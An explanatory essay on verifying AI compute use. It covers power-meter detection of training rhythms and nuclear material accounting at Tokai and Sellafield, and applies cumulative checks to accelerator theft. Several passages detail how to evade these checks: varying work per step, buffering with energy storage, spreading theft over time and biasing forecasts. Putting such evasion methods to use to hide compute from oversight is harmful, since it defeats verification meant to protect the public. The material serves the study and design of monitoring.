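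With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the tracker detected every run at drifts of up to 0.4 cycles per second. At the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second, it detected 96% of runs.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so the readings on an ordinary electricity bill would be useless. Detection fell to about a third when readings were averaged over a full second, because that cancels out a rhythm that repeats once a second.

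### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows. Irregular pauses hid up to 24% of windows, but the setting that hid the most made training take 159% longer. The only disguise that hid most windows varied the amount of work from one training step to the next. It hid up to 73% of windows and did not slow the chips down.

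Because a large run lasts for days or months, the verifier can combine the evidence from many windows in a cumulative check. For each window, let p be the share of windows without a large training run that score at least as high. The check starts at 1 and multiplies its running total by

1 ÷ (2√p).

A window with p = 1% multiplies the total by five, one with p = 25% leaves it unchanged, and one with p = 100% halves it. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000. If no large run is under way, these multipliers average 1, and if the windows are also independent, the total has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

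This check caught 44% of 200 simulated runs that used the most effective disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In 25 of the runs, the total did not tend to grow, so watching for longer would not have helped. Within six hours, the check caught every run that used the other form of varied work. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, whereas a verifier who responded to every five-minute window above the 1% threshold would have about three each day. In a real data centre, a background job lasting weeks could make false alarms cluster, so the verifier would need to measure the false-alarm rate on site.

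Varying the work makes a model learn less from the same amount of compute. To measure this, the researchers trained a small language model on 400 million tokens with each form of the disguise. Undisguised training reached the same result as the most effective form with about 207 million tokens, so that form required 93% more compute, or 81% more after the researchers adjusted the training settings. The other form hid fewer windows (55%) and required 267% more compute.

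If the 93% figure held at large scale, hiding a run that normally needs $100 million of compute would cost another $93 million. That would deter many companies, but perhaps not a government that badly wanted secrecy. The model in this test had only 30 million parameters, so the added cost for a frontier model could be quite different.

The meter detects a rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. The researchers simulated five such loads, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and a power controller that switched back and forth. More elaborate detectors, which combined the tracker's score with other features or used the shape of the power signal, labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. A verifier could list the known rhythms of a building's equipment and disregard them, but an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

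Energy storage installed to protect the electricity grid could also remove the signal. Large power swings can destabilise the grid, and the storage system in *EasyRider* spreads them over thirty seconds or more. A meter on the grid side would then record little or no rhythm, even while training ran at full speed. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to do this. They suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. *EasyRider* puts storage in each rack, so the verifier would need a meter in each rack too. With 72 accelerators per rack, a cluster of 10,000 would need about 139 meters instead of one.

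## Small losses spread over time: nuclear material accounting

The check on a building's power adds up weak evidence over many periods, which is an old idea in nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments don't divert material to weapons. A plant's operator knows how accurate the measurements are and could take a little material at a time, so the theory behind these inspections assumes that anyone diverting material plans around the check.

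### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors divide a plant into areas and compare the material that should be in each area with the material that is there. They call the gap "material unaccounted for", or MUF. DOE's *Material Unaccounted For*, a US Department of Energy page that draws on the IAEA's glossary and its model agreement with states, gives the formula:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

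The first three terms give the expected stock and the last is the actual stock, so a positive MUF means material seems to be missing. The calculation is called a material balance.

If an area holds only countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. Powders and liquids have to be weighed and sampled, so DOE expects a nonzero MUF for them even when nothing has gone wrong. The IAEA's agreements with states therefore require the agency to report each MUF with its limits of accuracy.

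*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence of Balance Periods* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) calculates these errors for a model of a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. The equipment holds about 451 kg of plutonium, and about 251 kg enters and leaves every five working days. If staff measure the stock every five days, MUF has a standard deviation of 4.0 kg. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, a loss in one period has to reach about 13.2 kg for the check to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

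The IAEA's planning figure for the plutonium in one bomb is 8 kg. A thief who took 2 kg in each of four accounting periods would have that much within a month. Each period's material balance would have about a 13% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

A single balance over several periods is better than separate balances at catching a thief who takes a little at a time. The stolen amounts add up, while some of the errors cancel because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. If staff overestimate that stock by 3 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg too low in the first period and 3 kg too high in the second. But the result of a long balance isn't known until the last period ends, which could be too late after a sudden large theft.

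### A shortfall at Tokai and a leak at Sellafield

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003)). This figure was a shipper/receiver difference, which is closely related to MUF but distinct from it. Power stations used computer models of their reactors to estimate the plutonium in the fuel they sent, and Tokai measured it after dissolving the fuel. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives the total extracted as 6.9 tonnes, so the gap was about 3% of that.

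On 1 April the science ministry cut the shortfall to 59 kg. Its report, MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), accounts for the other 147 kg:

| Where the plutonium had gone | Amount |
|---|---|
| Washed off filters into waste tanks, bypassing the tank where staff measured incoming plutonium | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay while the fuel was in storage | 29 kg |
| Stuck to discarded pieces of the fuel's metal casing | 12 kg |

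The remaining 59 kg was 0.9% of the plutonium processed, which the ministry and the IAEA considered reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor models. Both said there was no sign of diversion. They also needed the evidence they had from inspections and surveillance, because before the ministry explained the 206 kg, that figure alone could not rule out a slow theft of about 8 kg a year.

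UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed to sample the liquid waste in 1996, about seven years before the final correction. MEXT acknowledged that the explanation took too long.

At Sellafield in England, the missing material had leaked from a pipe in the THORP reprocessing plant. The pipe probably began to leak in July 2004 and broke in mid-January 2005. By the time anyone found the leak, 83,000 litres of liquid had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. The liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. None of it escaped from the cell, and the operator later recovered it.

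According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the operator's inquiry, THORP compared the amount of material in the fuel with the amount it measured after dissolving it, and the two normally agreed to within 0.45%. In about August 2004 the difference for one batch of fuel was 0.59%, which did not seem significant at the time. The next batch took until the end of January to process. Its result, a difference of 3%, arrived on 17 March, two months after the pipe broke.

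An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff blamed the complicated calculations and kept the plant running. In mid-April they received results of 3.9% and 9%, and on 20 April a camera inspection found the leaked liquid. That was about nine months after the leak began and nearly five weeks after the 3% result. Everyone the inquiry interviewed had believed so large a loss had to be a paperwork error.

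A sample taken from the cell's drainage pit in August 2004 had provided more direct evidence much earlier. It contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, but a computer link was down and the result did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The plant's control system also recorded how much liquid left one tank and how much arrived in the next. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, say that operators did not routinely look at these records, though a difference between the two amounts would have been noticeable only once the leak was large.

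### Why one long balance is the best test against a planner

In *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981), Avenhaus and Jaech examined whether an inspector should divide a long period into shorter ones and test each separately. They treated this as a contest with someone who can choose when to take the material, and found that a single balance over the whole period gives the highest chance of detection that an inspector can guarantee.

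The result depends on several assumptions set out in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994). The thief wants a fixed total and decides at the start how much to take in each period. The inspector doesn't know this plan but knows the typical size of the measurement errors, which follow a bell curve. The inspector limits the chance of a false alarm across all periods combined to, say, 5%. It matters only whether an alarm occurs, not when.

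Suppose the inspector adds up the MUFs from all the periods and tests only the total. If the thief takes an amount M altogether, the total rises by M, however the thief spreads it. The chance of an alarm is

Φ(M/s − z),

where s is the standard deviation of the total and z is the threshold in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a bell curve is less than x standard deviations above the mean. Nothing in the formula depends on timing, so the thief can't improve the odds by changing the plan.

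Other tests may do better against particular plans, but none can guarantee more, because the thief can choose a plan against which no test beats testing the total. If every period has independent errors of the same size, that plan is to take an equal amount each time. Each period's MUF then provides equally strong evidence. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem about choosing between two hypotheses, implies that the best test weights them equally, which amounts to adding them up.

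The thief should take more in periods when measurements are less accurate. If the errors are independent, the ideal amount to take is proportional to the square of their standard deviation, so the thief would take four times as much in a period when errors are twice as large. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be to take the most chips in the weeks when deadlines and crashed runs make forecasts least accurate.

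The same reasoning applies to dividing a plant into areas. Avenhaus and Spannagel (1997), in *Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors*, write that dividing a balance in time or space generally makes it less effective overall, though special cases may differ.

This guarantee makes detection slower, because the inspector tests only at the end. Avenhaus and colleagues measured the trade-off in their model plant over 60 periods of five working days. Each method in the table has a 5% chance of a false alarm over the full 300 days. The separate tests first subtract the part of each MUF that would be predicted from earlier MUFs.

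| Loss | One balance at the end | Running total, tested every period | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg, spread in the way hardest to detect | 94.5% | 90.3% | 21.9% |
| 50 kg, spread in the same way | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 kg, taken in two bursts of six periods each | 9.3% | 6.5% | 99.9% |

Testing the running total is a good compromise for slow losses. It can raise an alarm in any period, and it lowers the chance of detecting the 500 kg loss by only about four percentage points. The separate tests are far better at catching bursts, but a thief who knows that the inspector relies on them can steal slowly instead.

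The best strategy changes if early detection matters and the thief can stop after a suspicious result. Avenhaus and Zamir studied a two-period version of this problem and found that the inspector should be ready to raise an alarm after the first period. The equations were too complex to solve exactly, so they calculated examples numerically.

The balance also depends on honest figures. An operator who has removed 5 kg can overstate the closing stock by 5 kg, which brings MUF back to zero, much as WorldCom's managers brought their cost ratio back to 42%. Inspectors therefore make some measurements of their own. *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data* (Avenhaus and Leitner, 1983) describes a test that corrects MUF for the differences between the operator's measurements and the inspector's. In this example, the inspector would find 5 kg less in stock than the operator reported,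 and the correction would raise MUF from zero to 5 kg.

### Taking 100 accelerators for 26 weeks

Suppose someone takes 100 of the 10,000 accelerators in the invented cluster for 26 weeks, and forecast errors are independent from week to week. The theft adds 16,800 accelerator-hours to each week's difference, which is one standard deviation of the forecast error.

A weekly check with a threshold of three standard deviations goes off only if the forecast error supplies the other two. The chance of that is about 2.3% in any one week. Over 26 weeks, the chance of at least one alarm is

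1 − (1 − 0.0228)^26 ≈ 45%.

In a cumulative check over all 26 weeks, the theft contributes

26 × 16,800 = 436,800 hours.

The summed forecast errors have a standard deviation of

16,800 × √26 ≈ 85,700 hours.

The alarm threshold, three of these standard deviations, is about 257,000 hours. The theft exceeds it by about 180,000 hours, or 2.1 standard deviations, so the chance of an alarm is about 98%.

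The cumulative check also causes fewer false alarms. If nobody is taking anything, the 26 weekly checks have about a 3.5% chance of at least one alarm for excess use, compared with 0.13% for the single cumulative check.

The next table compares the two methods for other patterns of theft.

| Theft | Weekly checks | Cumulative check after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accelerators for 26 weeks | 45% | 98% |
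| 2,600 accelerators for one week | Almost 100% | 98% |
| 500 accelerators for one week | 98% | 2% |
| 19 accelerators for 26 weeks | 6% | 2% |

The thefts in the top two rows are equally large in total, so the cumulative check is equally likely to catch either. Those in the bottom two rows are also about the same size. The weekly checks catch the theft of 500 accelerators only because the thief took them all at once. If the thief had spread the same theft over 26 weeks, the chance of an alarm would barely exceed the false-alarm rate.

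A developer could use both methods with less than a 4% chance of a false alarm in 26 weeks. But Avenhaus and colleagues warn against running every available test at once, because that would produce too many false alarms.

The developer also doesn't have to wait 26 weeks. Among the methods they studied is the CUSUM test, which manufacturers use for quality control. Each week it subtracts an allowance from the difference and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it starts again from zero. Suppose the allowance is 8,400 hours and the alarm goes off at 84,000. A theft of 100 accelerators adds an average of

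16,800 − 8,400 = 8,400 hours

a week, so it reaches the threshold in about ten weeks. The weekly check would take 44 weeks on average. By a standard approximation, this CUSUM test would give a false alarm about once in 940 weeks, compared with once in 740 for the weekly check.

### When the errors do not cancel

These calculations are much too optimistic if the forecast tends to be wrong in the same direction every week. Avenhaus and colleagues found the same problem in their model plant. If the 4.0 kg errors were independent, their sum over 60 periods would have a standard deviation of about 31 kg. The actual figure was 154 kg, mainly because the measurements of incoming plutonium had a constant calibration error of about 1%, which is roughly 150 kg of the 15 or so tonnes that passed through the plant. Recalibrating the equipment after every period would have reduced the standard deviation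 to 20.8 kg, if the stock measurements had no lasting errors.

This also explains why the separate tests caught bursts but missed steady losses. The test estimates any constant error from earlier balances and subtracts it, which makes a burst stand out. But a constant theft looks the same as a constant error, so the test subtracts the theft too.

In the cluster, suppose the weekly error still has a standard deviation of 100 accelerators, but part of it, with a standard deviation of 50, stays the same for all 26 weeks. Project plans might, for example, consistently allow too little time for restarts. The remaining part varies independently and has a variance of 100² − 50² = 7,500. If an accelerator-week is one accelerator running for a week, the standard deviation of the sum is

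√(26 × 7,500 + 26² × 2,500) ≈ 1,370 accelerator-weeks,

compared with 510 if all the errors are independent. The theft of 2,600 accelerator-weeks is now only 1.9 standard deviations, and the chance of catching it falls from 98% to about 13%. A developer that didn't know about the lasting error would keep the old threshold of 1,530 accelerator-weeks. Its chance of a false alarm would then be about 13%, a hundred times what it expected.

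The developer could recalibrate by auditing every job in some weeks and comparing legitimate use with the forecast. Estimating the lasting error to within a standard deviation of 25 accelerators would take 12 audited weeks, and such thorough audits would probably find the theft without recalibration.

A bias in the forecast is easy to correct once it is known, but until then it can hide a theft completely. If the forecast is always 100 accelerators too high, a thief can take 100 and the differences will average zero. Teams might cause this bias innocently by asking for more chips than they need, and a thief who helps write the plans could cause it deliberately. If the forecast is always 100 too low, a cluster with no theft has a 98% chance of setting off the cumulative check.

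Even a rolling baseline that starts out accurate can come to include the theft. Suppose the expected figure is the average of the previous four weeks. A theft of 100 accelerators adds 100 to the first week's difference, then 75, 50 and 25, and nothing after that. The total is 250 accelerator-weeks instead of 2,600. Even with a threshold adjusted for this baseline, the cumulative check would have only about a 4% chance of catching the theft.

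### Computing time leaves no stock to recount

Avenhaus and Jaech studied a contest in which the thief needs a fixed amount of material. This fits someone who needs a certain number of accelerator-hours to train a model in secret, but not a cryptocurrency miner, who profits from every extra hour and can stop at any time.

A larger difference is that missing plutonium still exists somewhere. At Tokai, investigators found 94 kg still in the waste tanks and another 17 kg that had been sent to be turned into glass. Inspectors who doubt a balance can often measure the stock again. Investigators cannot remeasure accelerator-hours after they are used, so they have to rely on records made at the time. A cumulative check over 26 weeks therefore needs at least 26 weeks of telemetry, kept as an independent record.

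Compute has no stock to count, so there are also no stocktaking errors that cancel from one period to the next. If telemetry misses 5,000 hours of use one week, the next week's reading won't offset the error.

The MUF formula still works for computing time if the opening and closing stocks are both zero. The receipts are the hours the cluster can supply, and the shipments are the hours somebody can account for. In a normal week, these are

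1,680,000 − 1,500,000 − 60,000 − 120,000 = 0,

after subtracting scheduled jobs, maintenance and idle time. If telemetry shows only 103,200 idle hours while the other figures stay the same, 16,800 hours are unaccounted for, which is 100 accelerators running all week. No forecast is necessary, but like other reconciliations, this one misses jobs submitted under a stolen name.

Prepaid model credits are more like plutonium because unused credits form a stock. Suppose an evaluator starts the month with $2 million of credits, receives no more, and logs $400,000 of use. It should have $1.6 million left. If the provider shows a balance of $1 million, $600,000 is unaccounted for. The evaluator can check the balance again the next day to see whether it is still falling.
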